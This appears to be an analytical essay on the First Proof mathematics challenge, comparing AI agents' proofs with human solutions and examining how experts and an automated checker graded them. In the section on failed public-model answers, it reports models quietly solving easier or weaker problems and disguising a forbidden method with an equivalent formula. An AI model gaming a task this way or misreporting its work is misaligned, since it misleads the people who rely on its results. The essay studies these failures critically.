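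If an involution on a finite complex has no fixed points, the Euler characteristic of the complex is twice that of the quotient, so it is even. Agent A assumed that the same holds for any manifold, using a version of the Euler characteristic suited to non-compact spaces. In that version, a rationally acyclic universal cover has Euler characteristic $1$ or $-1$, which is odd. Under Agent A's assumption, an element of order 2 therefore could not act on the cover without fixed points, and the problem would be solved in a few lines.

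But the universal cover has infinitely many cells, and the rule can then fail. The simplest example is the infinite-dimensional sphere. It has two cells in every dimension, so counting cells gives $2-2+2-2+\dots$, which has no value, and one has to use homology to define the Euler characteristic. The sphere has the homology of a point, so its Euler characteristic is 1. The antipodal map has no fixed points, and its quotient, infinite-dimensional projective space, has the rational homology of a point, so its Euler characteristic is also 1. The rule would require the sphere's Euler characteristic to be twice that of the quotient.

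The failure can also occur in finite dimensions, and Weinberger gives a three-dimensional example in his comments on the problem. He starts with an ordinary sphere and its antipodal map, attaches infinitely many pairs of spheres that the involution swaps, and then fills the holes with pairs of solid balls. The resulting space and its quotient are both rationally acyclic, so both have Euler characteristic 1.

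He wrote these comments about the public models that the organisers had tested, some of which made the same mistake. The models also relied on a false lemma about a number that is supposed to detect fixed points. Weinberger refutes it with the example of moving every point on the real line one unit to the right, which leaves no point fixed, but the number is $-1$ instead of 0.

#### The human proof

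Cappell, Weinberger and Yan also compare two closed manifolds with involutions, one free and the other with fixed points. They rescale over the real numbers in the same way, so that only the sign of the degree matters, and then apply the Novikov conjecture to show that the map has degree one. Agent B therefore found the main idea of the human proof, but used a different version of the signature.

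The proofs differ in how they use the fixed points. The human proof uses a method from a 1987 paper by Weinberger. It shows, by a geometric construction, that the class each manifold represents in the mod 2 homology of $\Gamma$ depends only on the fixed points of the involution. This class is zero for the manifold with a free involution and non-zero for the other, although a map of degree one should match the two classes. Agent B's proof needs only the parity of $D$, so its ending is easier to check.

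### Problem 8: smoothing a surface with corners

Problem 8 is set in four-dimensional space, with coordinates $q_1,p_1,q_2,p_2$. In mechanics, these could be the positions and momenta of two particles moving along a line. The symplectic area of a small piece of surface is the sum of the signed areas of its projections onto the $(q_1,p_1)$ and $(q_2,p_2)$ planes. A surface is Lagrangian if every small piece of it has symplectic area zero.

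For example, let $K$ be the set of points whose first two coordinates lie on the outline of a square in the first plane and whose last two lie on the outline of a square in the second. Topologically $K$ is a torus, but it has 16 flat faces, each the product of two sides. Each face projects to a line segment in both planes, so its symplectic area is zero. Four faces meet at every vertex, as Problem 8 requires.

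Rounding the corners of both squares smooths this surface, but the problem also requires a Hamiltonian isotopy, which is a motion driven by an energy function, like that of a mechanical system. There must be a smooth Lagrangian surface $K_t$ for each $t$ between 0 and 1. These surfaces must approach $K$ as $t$ goes to 0, and the isotopy must connect them all.

Simple rounding fails this condition because a Hamiltonian isotopy preserves symplectic areas. If the squares have side 1, rounding the corners with quarter circles of radius 0.1 reduces the area inside each outline to about 0.991, while a radius of 0.05 leaves about 0.998. So no Hamiltonian isotopy carries one of the resulting tori to the other. To fix this, the curve can bulge slightly outside the square near each corner so that it always encloses an area of exactly 1.

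Mohammed Abouzaid asks whether a smoothing of this kind exists for every polyhedral Lagrangian surface with four faces at each vertex. Most such surfaces are not products, so one cannot smooth them by rounding two outlines.

#### Rounding the vertices

Agent B first shows that every such surface looks like the square example near its vertices. Let $r_1,r_2,r_3,r_4$ be the directions of the four edges at a vertex, in order around it, and suppose that they span all four dimensions. Write $\omega(a,b)$ for the symplectic area of the parallelogram with sides $a$ and $b$. Neighbouring edges bound a Lagrangian face, so

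$$\omega(r_1,r_2)=\omega(r_2,r_3)=\omega(r_3,r_4)=\omega(r_4,r_1)=0.$$

If $\omega(r_1,r_3)$ were also zero, then $r_1$ would have zero area with every vector in the space, which is impossible for a non-zero vector. So $\omega(r_1,r_3)$ is non-zero, and so is $\omega(r_2,r_4)$ for the same reason. The space therefore splits into the plane of $r_1$ and $r_3$ and the plane of $r_2$ and $r_4$, and the surface near the vertex is the product of a corner in each plane. The argument depends on having four faces, because each edge then has only one non-neighbouring edge.

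Agent B replaces each of the two corners with a smooth curve. Each curve goes slightly outside its corner to offset the area that the rounding cuts off, so the net area between the curve and the corner is zero. The product of the two curves is a smooth Lagrangian surface.

It treats separately the case where the four edges span only three dimensions. The surface is then a crease, two flat half-planes that meet along a line. Abouzaid overlooks this case in his lemma about vertices, where he states that every vertex that isn't flat is a product of two corners. On a crease, two of the edges form a straight line, so they are not the sides of a corner. The omission is harmless because a crease is an edge with an extra vertex marked on it, and he has another lemma for edges.

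#### Joining the roundings along the edges

The rounding at a vertex is a product, so it gives each edge leaving the vertex a curved cross-section that stays the same along the edge. The rounding at the other end usually gives the edge a different cross-section, so Agent B has to turn one curve gradually into the other.

It compares the two curves in a plane $W$ that it gets by ignoring the direction of the edge. Both enclose zero net area with the original corner, so an area-preserving flow in $W$ carries one to the other. Let $H_s$ be the energy function that drives this flow, where $s$ is the distance along the edge. The joining surface consists of the points

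$$\bigl(s,\,-H_s(c),\,c\bigr),$$

where $c$ runs along the cross-section at distance $s$. The middle coordinate is a shift in the one remaining direction. Changing the cross-section on its own would create symplectic area, and the shift creates an equal and opposite amount. Agent B checks this cancellation correctly. The construction is called a Lagrangian suspension, and an expert quoted by Feng and colleagues considered it "overkill but fine".

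To get the whole family $K_t$, Agent B scales the roundings by $t$ and the energy functions by $t^2$. At $t=0.1$, the cross-sections are a tenth of their original size and the sideways shifts a hundredth. Both vanish as $t$ goes to 0, so the surfaces approach $K$.

#### The gaps in Agent B's proof

The experts found no errors in the argument, but most thought parts of the edge and shrinking steps were vague. Five of the seven accepted the proof anyway.

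On the edges, Agent B states without argument that the joining surface merges "flawlessly" with the roundings at the vertices. It spreads the change of cross-section over the whole edge, apart from "small neighborhoods" of the ends, without checking that these neighborhoods are long enough to clear the roundings. It also limits the size of the roundings only by the lengths of the edges. Another part of the surface may pass closer than that, so the first smooth surface, $K_1$, could intersect itself.

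Starting with small enough roundings and changing the cross-section only in the middle of each edge fixes both problems. One must also check that the coordinates from the two ends are compatible, since they can differ by a slant. Near each end, the rounded edge has a constant cross-section and no sideways shift, so the curve it gives in $W$ does not depend on the slant.

The other gap concerns flux. As $t$ changes, a loop on $K_t$ moves and sweeps out a sheet. The symplectic area of this sheet is the flux, and it must be zero for every loop for the motion to be Hamiltonian. Agent B concludes that the flux is zero because each local change encloses no net area, but it never follows a loop around the surface. The same expert called its explanation "sketchy to say the least".

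A short argument fills this gap too. Sliding the loop along the surface doesn't change the flux, so one can move the loop away from the vertices and have it cross each edge near one end, where the cross-section is a shrunken copy of a fixed curve. On the flat faces, the loop doesn't move, so it sweeps out no area. At each crossing, it sweeps out the area between two copies of the curve at different sizes. Both copies enclose zero net area with the corner, so this area is also zero. The flux is therefore zero, and a standard theorem extends the motion of the surface to a Hamiltonian isotopy of the whole space.

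The public models that the organisers tested had similar trouble at this stage. One proof contains the claim that the edges and vertices have separate neighbourhoods, although every edge meets a vertex. Another rounds the vertices and then treats the edges as unchanged. Abouzaid thought changes of coordinates could repair both proofs "at the cost of significant computations". Agent B avoids the second mistake by starting from the cross-sections that the vertex roundings leave, and it avoids most of the coordinate changes by comparing these cross-sections in $W$.

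Agent A's answer to Problem 8 also leaves the joining step too vague. One expert whom Feng and colleagues consulted found "some gaps, arguably errors" in it, and another thought it was not quite correct but "not far off".

#### How Abouzaid avoids the gluing

In the human solution, Abouzaid describes the whole smooth surface by a single function. For example, a corner in the plane can be rotated to become the graph of $y=|x|$, and $|x|$ is the derivative of $x|x|/2$. For any smooth curve $y=g(x)$ near the corner, $g$ is the derivative of some smooth function $G$. Abouzaid works with the difference $f=G-x|x|/2$, which he calls a smoothing function. The net area between the curve and the corner is the total change in $f$ from one side to the other, so a rounding has zero net area exactly when $f$ returns to its starting value.

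Smoothing functions are easy to combine. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ each make $x|x|/2$ smooth when added to it, then so does any weighted average of them whose weights vary smoothly. Abouzaid can therefore choose a smoothing function near each vertex, edge and face and blend them with weights that add up to 1, instead of having to fit pieces of surface together along the edges.

To do this in four dimensions, he needs a direction in which to measure the distance from $K$ to a nearby surface. He attaches a Lagrangian plane to every point of $K$. A nearby Lagrangian surface that crosses each plane once then corresponds to a smoothing function. The planes must vary smoothly from one vertex to the next, so this proof also interpolates along the edges. But the set of allowed planes at an edge is contractible, so it has no holes or separate pieces, and he can always join the choices at the two ends.

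He also has to show that some smoothing functions are small enough to keep the surface close to $K$. Dividing a large smoothing function by ten would stop it from smoothing the corner, so he instead squeezes the blending into a strip of width $\epsilon$ around the edges. The weights then change at a rate of about $1/\epsilon$, but the blended functions differ by only about $\epsilon^2$ there, so this changes the slope by about $\epsilon$.

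The flux needs no separate check because the isotopy from one smooth surface to another is Hamiltonian. It gradually changes the first surface's function into the second's, and the difference between the two functions gives the energy function.

Abouzaid also leaves some steps to the reader, such as extending the planes across the interior of each face, a step he calls standard. Agent B's proof needs fewer new definitions, but it depends on straight edges and linear coordinates in four-dimensional space. Abouzaid chose his method so that experts could readily extend it to other symplectic manifolds of any dimension.

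## Who judged the proofs and by what standard

Feng and colleagues at DeepMind chose the mathematicians who judged Aletheia's proofs. For each problem, the team obtained what it calls "independent feedback" from at least two academic mathematicians, some of them partly affiliated with Google. The team asked more people when the experts felt less confident.

### The experts and their votes

The feedback was independent only in a narrow sense. The experts may well have formed their opinions separately, but the company that built the system chose the experts, decided when to ask for more opinions and reported the results. The review was not blind either. One expert's comment on Problem 8, which concerns smoothing surfaces, mentions "both agents", so at least that expert knew an AI had written the proofs.

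It is also unclear how many of the experts were outsiders. Nine of the report's 17 authors have university posts, so they too are academics with a Google affiliation, and Feng and colleagues do not say whether any of the nine voted. Feng and colleagues thank 25 people for help but do not say who judged which proof. One of the 25 is Jim Fowler, presumably the Fowler whose thesis settled the odd-prime case of Problem 7, on lattices and manifolds. He would have been an excellent judge of that problem, but readers cannot tell whether he judged it.

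Three outside specialists approved Agent B's proof for Problem 8 before the deadline, but a mathematician at Google then expressed reservations. This is the only disagreement on record, and it does not suggest that Google's own people were more lenient.

The public could check the proofs too. The team's results table links to a thread on the First Proof Zulip forum for each of the six problems, where other mathematicians, including the organisers, could comment. OpenAI first believed that its own answer to Problem 2, on matrix groups, was likely correct, but the organisers' commentary and further analysis by the community changed its mind. Nobody on a forum has a duty to read a proof closely, so a public thread helps only if people who know the field choose to do so.

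Feng and colleagues give the experts' votes twice, in a summary table and in the text, and the numbers do not quite match:

| Problem | Rated correct, summary table | Rated correct, text |
|---|---|---|
| 2, matrix groups | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| 5, algebraic topology | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| 7, lattices and manifolds | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 8, smoothing surfaces | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 9, tensors | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
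| 10, numerical algorithm | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The favourable votes come to 22 of 24 in the summary table but 20 of 22 in the text, and Feng and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have received a late fourth opinion on each of Problems 2 and 5 and updated only the table. Either way, the vote on both problems was unanimous.

According to the text, all four experts accepted Agent A's "solutions" to Problem 9. The plural probably includes the preferred answer, which came from Agent A's abandoned third variant. Two experts also accepted Agent B's answer.

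### What "correct" meant

The team counted a proof as correct if it was "publishable after minor revisions, within the established range of the peer review process". A journal referee who asks for minor revisions believes the author can make them without new ideas, so the standard tolerates small slips, missing details and poor citations. InfoQ (2026) reported that experts had judged "6 of the 10 proposed solutions" to be of this quality, but Aletheia offered solutions to only six problems.

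Feng and colleagues consider their reading consistent with standards the organisers had expressed on Zulip, but stress that it is only their interpretation. It seems reasonable, since "requires minor revisions" was one of the two highest grades in the organisers' second batch. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that this grade alone does not make a proof ready for publication.

The organisers' citation rule is stricter than the usual standards in the literature. It requires precise statement numbers and sources that are peer-reviewed or on arXiv. Feng and colleagues admit that many of Aletheia's proofs break this rule, but argue that the proofs meet those usual standards.

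The six preferred answers differ a good deal in how precisely they cite their sources. The proof for Problem 5 gives a theorem, definition or section number for nearly every source, while the proof for Problem 2 gives none for the two papers it cites. For Problem 7, Agent B cites a 55-page paper by Kasparov as a whole and gives no reference for Selberg's lemma. The proof for Problem 8 names a theorem of Weinstein and a method of Moser without a reference for either. The answers to Problems 9 and 10 cite nothing, although the argument for Problem 9 needs only linear algebra.

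A grader who applied the citation rule literally would therefore fail the proofs for Problems 2, 7 and 8, and perhaps the answer to Problem 10. That would be harsh, since the sources are real. The appeal to common practice is fair for Weinstein's theorem, which any symplectic geometer knows, but weaker for Kasparov's paper, where a reader has to find the right theorem among many.

The standard assumes that an author will make the revisions, but the team never asked Aletheia for any. The experts therefore had to guess how large a revision would be without seeing one. This hardly mattered for five of the problems, but it became the main issue for Problem 8.

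### How the verdicts changed

The team's e-mail to the organisers on 13 February included its verdicts on the eleven answers it had rated by then, two of them from the third variant. The published report, dated 25 February, reverses three of those verdicts and weakens a fourth.

| Answer | Verdict on 13 February | Published verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 7, Agent B | Probably incorrect | Correct | The proof arrived late, and the team guessed before it could check it |
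| Problem 8, Agent A | Correct | Inadequate | Experts looked more closely after quick appraisals |
| Problem 8, Agent B | Correct | Correct, with a question mark | A Google mathematician had doubts, and the team consulted more experts |
| Problem 10, Agent A | Incorrect | Correct | The lead author had misunderstood an expert |

On 13 February the team believed that it had solved five problems. Problem 7 became the sixth only after the organisers had published their solutions. The text of Agent B's proof was already fixed, so the delay could not have improved it. But reviewers could now compare it with a human proof that uses the same main idea. The comparison would have made Agent B's proof easier to follow and might have made reviewers more willing to trust it.

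The original verdict on that proof deserves little weight. The team lacked expertise in the area and had found no error, but thought the proof was probably wrong based on their experience with solutions of similar complexity.

The change on Agent A's answer to Problem 8 is more worrying, because all three experts had approved the answer before it failed a closer check. So a unanimous vote of three is weak evidence if the voters read quickly. The final verdict on Problem 7 also depends on three people, and the one on Problem 10 depends on two. Feng and colleagues describe the final evaluations as more careful than the early ones, but they do not say how long anyone spent on a proof.

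For Problem 10, the experts eventually preferred the answer that the team had marked as incorrect. The mistake did not affect the score, but it shows that an expert's verdict could be misreported even when the expert had read the proof correctly.

### The split on Problem 8

Seven people judged Agent B's proof for Problem 8. Four were specialists in symplectic geometry, the problem's field, and three worked in adjacent areas. Five rated the proof correct, while one specialist and one mathematician from an adjacent area considered it incomplete.

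Three outside specialists had approved the proof before the deadline, and the team looked for more opinions only after the internal mathematician expressed reservations. If those three are also the three specialists in the final majority, which seems likely, then the other four people split two to two. The final count of five to two would then overstate the support among those who judged the proof after someone had questioned it.

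Feng and colleagues concluded that all seven essentially agreed about the mathematics. The seven disagreed about how much detail a proof needs. None found an error, but most found the edge and shrinking steps vague and thought the proof needed revision before publication. One supporter conceded that the proof was not perfect but found it "reasonable to count it as a correct proof". One critic called the joining step the shakiest part and wrote that "it is fair to object that more detail is needed at this step".

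There is a good case for accepting the proof, because the missing arguments are short and don't change its plan. Human authors also leave gaps, as Abouzaid does in his own solution. A specialist can often see immediately how to fill such gaps, so it makes sense that most of the specialists were satisfied.

The critics can reply that these particular steps are not routine, because rounding a single corner is fairly easy and much of the difficulty is in fitting the pieces together. A referee could ask a human author to explain the claim that the pieces merge "flawlessly" (Agent B's word), and the reply would soon show whether the author had an argument, but nobody asked Aletheia to explain it.

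The verdict on Agent A's answer makes the majority's position a little harder to defend. The same critic thought the joining step needed more detail in both agents' proofs, yet the team classed Agent A's as inadequate and the other as correct. One expert suspected errors in Agent A's version, but another thought it nearly correct.

Published grading rules differ on how to treat a missing argument. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) includes one policy for olympiad-style solutions and another for First Proof answers. Under the olympiad policy, a missing nontrivial argument is a substantial fault, even when the strategy is clear. Only routine details that a competent reader can readily supply count as minor. Under the First Proof policy, a gap is minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, and there is no verified reason why the route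 fails, even if the missing argument is hard to fill in or a journal would want more detail.

Agent B's proof would pass under the First Proof policy. Agent A's might pass too, unless its suspected errors were real and affected the core of the argument. Under the olympiad policy, Agent B's proof would pass only if the grader regarded the missing arguments as routine, and the seven experts could not agree on whether they were.

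The majority has the better case under the standard that DeepMind's team chose, because a competent author could make the revisions in about a page. The proof is weaker as evidence of what Aletheia can do without help, since the agent did not write that page and people had to judge that it could be written. The question mark beside this verdict in Feng and colleagues' table is a fairer summary than the count of six.

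### A blind regrade

The best outside evidence on the six verdicts comes from *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Georgia Tech researchers who built a competing agent. They recruited ten mathematicians to grade several systems' answers to the first batch, including Aletheia's, and hid the systems' names and randomized the order of the answers. At least three experts judged each problem independently, and the researchers paid them by the hour regardless of their verdicts.

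The experts could call an answer correct, inconclusive or incorrect. "Correct" meant that the answer had no substantive error and no unresolved gap, which is stricter about missing detail than "publishable after minor revisions". Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every expert agreed. Five of Aletheia's six answers passed, and the other was inconclusive because the experts disagreed.

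Applying the same rule to the votes that DeepMind's team collected also gives five correct answers and one inconclusive one. Zhao and colleagues do not name the inconclusive problem, but it is most likely Problem 8, in which case the two panels agree on all six. If it was another problem, each panel doubted a different proof, and two of the six verdicts are less certain than they appeared from the original votes.

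The people who recruited this panel also had a conflict of interest, because their own system was in the comparison. But that gave them no reason to be generous to Aletheia, so their result is more convincing than a favourable review commissioned by Google. The blinding was probably imperfect, since Aletheia's proofs had been public since February and anyone who had followed the Zulip threads could have recognised them. Zhao and colleagues also point out that their experts had limited time and that the experts' opinions are no substitute for a machine-checked proof.

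### An automated check, step by step

In June 2026 Yifeng Sun, an independent researcher, tested whether an AI checker could tell good First Proof answers from bad ones. The checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* splits a proof into small steps and tries to write out each one in full, rather than looking for errors directly. The theory is that a step it can't write out in full probably has a gap.

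For every step, the agent lists what the conclusion depends on, sorted into facts supplied by the proof, outside theorems, and routine background. Sun illustrates this with the step from "$a^2$ is even" to "$a$ is even" in the usual proof that $\sqrt2$ is irrational. The proof supplies the facts that $a^2$ is even and that $a$ is a whole number. The outside theorem is that any whole number with an even square is even.

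Each step begins as "open". The agent may mark it "verified" only if it has a proof or a precise source for every outside theorem, in the exact form the step uses. It may mark a step "flawed" only if it can identify a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it must then re-examine that objection. *Turing Agent* (2026) states in a survey of evaluation methods that step-level verification separates unresolved steps from demonstrated errors.

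The agent accepts a proof when it has verified every step. It rejects one when it confirms a flaw, or when it has resumed work five times in a row without progress. A rejected proof may therefore have no confirmed flaw.

#### The test set and the scores

Sun assembled 21 proofs. Ten were invalid: eight from the public models that the organisers had tested, Agent A's answer to Problem 7, and OpenAI's answer to Problem 2. Of the eleven valid proofs, two came from OpenAI and nine from Aletheia. Sun took the labels for those nine from DeepMind's report, and counted Agent B's answer to Problem 8 as valid despite the split vote. The agent's score measures agreement with DeepMind's verdicts, so it cannot confirm them.

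Sun compared the agent with three simpler ways of using GPT-5.4 or its coding version, Codex. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 | Total, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex reads the whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex checks sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

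Sun writes that the agent significantly outperformed all the baselines, but the sentence-by-sentence method judged the same number of proofs correctly. The agent rejected one more invalid proof than that method and accepted one fewer valid proof. All three baselines repeatedly accepted Agent A's proof for Problem 7, so that proof accounts for the agent's entire advantage on invalid proofs. Someone who wants to avoid accepting invalid proofs would still prefer the agent, but a difference of one proof is weak evidence that it is better at rejecting them.

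When Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro in a single prompt to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, it classified all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects that Google had tuned the model, directly or indirectly, on First Proof material from the internet, and so does not treat the result as evidence that a single prompt is better than the agent. Sun searched the logs of the agent's runs for signs of exposure to First Proof discussions and repeated any run that had them.

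#### Agent A's proof for Problem 7

In all three runs, Sun's agent rejected Agent A's answer, which contained a false rule about Euler characteristics. For a harder test, Sun kept only the first of the answer's two arguments and added the assumption that the lattice is a group of matrices, so that the agent could not reject the proof for omitting that assumption. The agent rejected this version in nine of ten runs. In the other run, it accepted the proof, having marked the false step as verified at the start without checking it carefully.

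The nine rejections are less impressive than they look because the agent marked the right step as flawed but gave the wrong reason, as Sun acknowledges. It objected that the rule contradicts facts established earlier in the proof. The rule does contradict them, but Agent A was arguing by contradiction, so this was the intended result.

#### Agent B's proof for Problem 7

The agent failed to verify Agent B's proof in any of the three main runs, because it would not assume that the lattice is a group of matrices. It accepted the proof once Sun supplied that assumption and a sketch of the reference solution. The sketch was a large hint, so the agent did not check the proof unaided.

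According to the log of a successful run, much of the proof came to depend on two facts that Agent B uses without citing a source, both about the link between a manifold's symmetric signature and its Hirzebruch class. The agent found what seemed to be a contradiction with a theorem of Rosenberg and Weinberger and marked the step as flawed. It then noticed that the theorem was about a different version of the signature and withdrew the objection. It used another theorem by the same two mathematicians to justify the first fact, and used known results to argue for the second.

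The run gives some support to the human verdict, since the agent closely examined the most technical part of the proof and found missing references but no false claim. It also suggests that the "minor revisions" would involve adding sources for both facts, and probably a few lines of argument for one of them.

#### Problems 8 and 10

The agent accepted Agent B's proof for Problem 8, while the baselines tended to reject it. Sun calls the baselines' complaints about this and other valid proofs imaginary gaps or quibbles over notation. That seems too dismissive for Problem 8, where most of the human experts also found parts of the argument vague. The agent works by filling gaps, so its approval fits the majority's view that these gaps can be filled. But it may instead have overlooked them, as it once overlooked the false step in Problem 7, and Sun does not report how it handled the disputed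 steps.

The agent rejected both of Aletheia's answers to Problem 10, including the preferred one. This is the closest thing to a later challenge to any of the five unanimous verdicts. The problem requires only that the kernel matrix be positive semi-definite, which allows zeros on its diagonal. With a zero there, the inversion that both answers use to speed up the calculation can fail. Sun attributes the rejection to an unstated convention that kernels have positive diagonals, as those used in practice normally do.

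The objection is correct as the problem is worded, but it is easy to answer. When a positive semi-definite matrix has a zero on its diagonal, every entry in that row and column is also zero. The corresponding unknowns have no effect on the result, so the solver can leave them out.

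## How other systems did on the same ten problems

Public chatbots solved two of the ten First Proof problems in the organisers' trials. An unreleased OpenAI model probably solved five, including two on which Aletheia abstained. If so, Aletheia and OpenAI's model together solved every problem except Problem 1, on shifted random fields, and Problem 3, on random processes.

### The organisers' trials of public models

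Abouzaid and colleagues list different models in two parts of their paper, probably because they tested in two rounds. Their account of choosing the questions lists Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, which they used during the weeks when they tried out about 20 candidate questions. The introduction mentions GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, which they used on 4 and 5 February in the trials behind the published comments. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Tamara Kolda, who set Problem 10, calls the Google system "Gemini Deep Research", which seems to be a slip because that is a different product.

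The organisers used two prompts. Both told the model that the question had an answer and asked for a complete, rigorous solution as a LaTeX document. One added that the answer might not be on the internet, and the other told the model not to search the web.

Two models and two prompts produced up to four answers per problem, and the organisers commented mainly on the best ones. The score of two out of ten therefore also reflects the best of several answers, although each answer came from a single query.

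#### The two correct answers

The best answer to Problem 9, on tensors, came from the prompt that ruled out web search. It used the same polynomials as the human and Aletheia solutions but a different proof, which Joe Kileel found essentially correct and "somewhat fidgety". Some other runs wrongly concluded that no such polynomials exist. Ruling out search made the model less likely to have looked up Kileel's 2024 paper on the three-index case, though the paper may have been in its training data.

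Both models solved Problem 10, on a numerical algorithm. Kolda judged the best answer to be better than her own in one respect, because it needed less computation.

In a single attempt, a public chatbot could solve two of the six problems credited to Aletheia. The other four, Problems 2, 5, 7 and 8, are better evidence that the agent can do something the chatbots could not.

#### How the other answers failed

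Several answers solved an easier problem. On Problem 3, some answers used the standard method that Lauren Williams had ruled out, sometimes disguising it by replacing the forbidden polynomials with an equivalent formula. Others replaced the polynomials with simpler relatives, for which Williams and two colleagues had already published a suitable random process. On Problem 2, about matrix groups, some answers solved a weaker version, and only some of those acknowledged it.

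Answers also often relied on false premises. In some answers to Problem 1, the model assumed that the $\Phi^4_3$ measure has the same probability-zero events as the free field, a simpler distribution without interactions. Its reasoning from there was valid, but the false assumption led it to the wrong answer, that shifting the fields doesn't change which events have probability zero. The best attempt at Problem 2 also failed because it relied on a supposedly standard existence result that is never true.

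Problem 4, on polynomials with real roots, shows a plan that could not have worked. The problem resembles Stam's inequality from information theory, which states that for independent random variables $X$ and $Y$,

$$\frac{1}{I(X+Y)}\ge\frac{1}{I(X)}+\frac{1}{I(Y)}.$$

Here $I$ is the Fisher information, which is large when a distribution is sharply concentrated. Problem 4 concerns the same inequality with polynomials in place of random variables and $I$ replaced by a quantity $\Phi$, which is large when a polynomial's roots are close together.

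One proof of Stam's inequality uses score functions, which determine the Fisher information. Its key step expresses the score function of $X+Y$ as an average of the score function of $X$. Only one run attempted Problem 4 for polynomials of degree 4 and above, and it tried to imitate this proof. But it considered only the score function of the combined polynomial, so it had no way to compare it with those of the two original polynomials. It also did not use the assumption that the roots are real, and the inequality is false without that assumption. Nikhil Srivastava, who set the problem, could therefore rule out the whole strategy as well as point to a false step in it.

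The answers to Problems 5 and 8 came closer to being correct. On Problem 5, in algebraic topology, the best answers from both models had essentially the right definition and the right criterion, but parts of the proofs were sketchy or garbled. On Problem 8, about smoothing surfaces, the best two answers had the right idea at the corners but joined the pieces incorrectly.

These near misses make the gap between two and six solved problems harder to interpret. The organisers judged their own trials, while DeepMind's experts asked whether a proof was publishable after minor revisions. A panel using DeepMind's standard might have judged the public models less harshly on Problem 5. Problem 8 is a clearer case, because Mohammed Abouzaid found errors in the public models' proofs, whereas the experts who read Agent B's proof found only missing detail.

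### OpenAI's internal model

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems at midnight Pacific time on 14 February, one minute after the organisers' deadline. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

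By 20 February OpenAI had given up on its proof for Problem 2. That left its proofs for Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, and the company said several other attempts were still under review. Scientific American still counted five apparently correct proofs in an article published after the organisers announced their second batch.

OpenAI's model was in training throughout the week. James Lee, the OpenAI researcher who first tried it on the problems, says it could solve Problems 9 and 10 at the start. By OpenAI's estimate, it solved at least three more as training continued, including Problem 6, on graphs, and Problem 4 two days later. The five proofs therefore came from successively better versions of the model, and OpenAI could try a later version on a problem that an earlier one had failed to solve. OpenAI does not give the number of attempts.

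#### The human part

OpenAI describes its supervision as limited, but it took several forms:

- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- For some proofs, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts after experts had commented.
- They passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style.
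- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

The retry suggestions are the most serious departure from autonomy. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reported that the company had not fed the model proof strategies, which is true only in the sense that the strategies had come up in the model's own earlier attempts. Someone still needed mathematical judgment to recognise which of them were promising. DeepMind's team considered exchanges like the requests for clarification borderline and avoided them.

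The organisers let people use AI systems however they liked, so it is too strong to call OpenAI's human input "strictly against the rules", as the host of the blog that published Kolda's essay does. But the organisers' definition of a solution excludes human mathematical ideas, so even if all five of OpenAI's proofs are correct, some may not count as solutions.

Nobody outside OpenAI can determine which ones do. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reported that the researchers had not kept clear records of the transcripts. OpenAI's 20 February update added an appendix of prompts meant to simulate the manual interactions. According to The Stack, the researchers believed a prompting technique could now replace the human part, but they had tested it on only one of the proofs. Pachocki called the effort a "chaotic sprint" and said the methodology "leaves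 a lot to be desired".

### Public Deep Think and the community attempts

Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff assembled an answer to Problem 10 from outputs of the public Gemini 3 Deep Think, and it was sent to the organisers in the same e-mail as Aletheia's solutions. It contains two complete methods and a recommendation to use the first, which is the same as Agent A's.

The second method uses the kernel matrix itself as the preconditioner. It is slower per iteration when there is a lot of data, but unlike the human solution and Agent B's, it comes with a bound on the condition number of the resulting system, which limits the number of iterations the solver needs. The document includes a short derivation of this bound.

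Feng and colleagues report no expert votes on this answer. The human selection was probably not needed to get a correct answer, since the organisers had already got one from each public model with a single query, but it may have helped find the faster method.

Armstrong and colleagues announced that they had "AI-solved" Problems 3 and 10, with both answers still under audit. They worked over many rounds. When the model was stuck, they told it to plan a strategy for several agents exploring different paths. When it produced a candidate proof, they had one model break the argument into statements and rewrite each of them, then had a different model audit the rewrite. The models could often find bugs in proofs of statements they could not prove themselves.

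They also told one model to use any number of agents, and it kept launching new ones for hours until they killed the process by hand. One round produced 60 pages of LaTeX. They concluded that it is better to ask for the shortest version of the argument early and often than to trim at the end.

Althöfer and Wolz, two other participants, passed all ten problems between several AI systems and found most of the answers "not fully satisfying". Their most interesting result came after the deadline, on Problem 6, which asks only whether some positive constant $c$ exists. A larger $c$ is a stronger result. OpenAI's proof gives 1/256 and Daniel Spielman's gives 1/42. On 19 February, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking built on OpenAI's argument to produce a two-page improvement to 1/20. If that is right, a public model that could not find a proof improved OpenAI's beyond Spielman's human result within days of seeing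 it. But the confirmation Wolz mentions came from ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence.

### The results side by side

The systems worked under such different conditions that these need to come before the scores.

| System | Access | Human input | Tries per problem | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, organisers' trials | Public | None after the prompt | One for each model and prompt | The organisers |
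| OpenAI's model | Unreleased, still in training | Retry suggestions, requests for clarification, choice of best attempt | A few for some problems, exact number not given | Experts OpenAI consulted, then the organisers' comments and the community |
| Aletheia | Internal agent | None in writing the proofs, but a choice between two answers | Usually two | Experts DeepMind chose |
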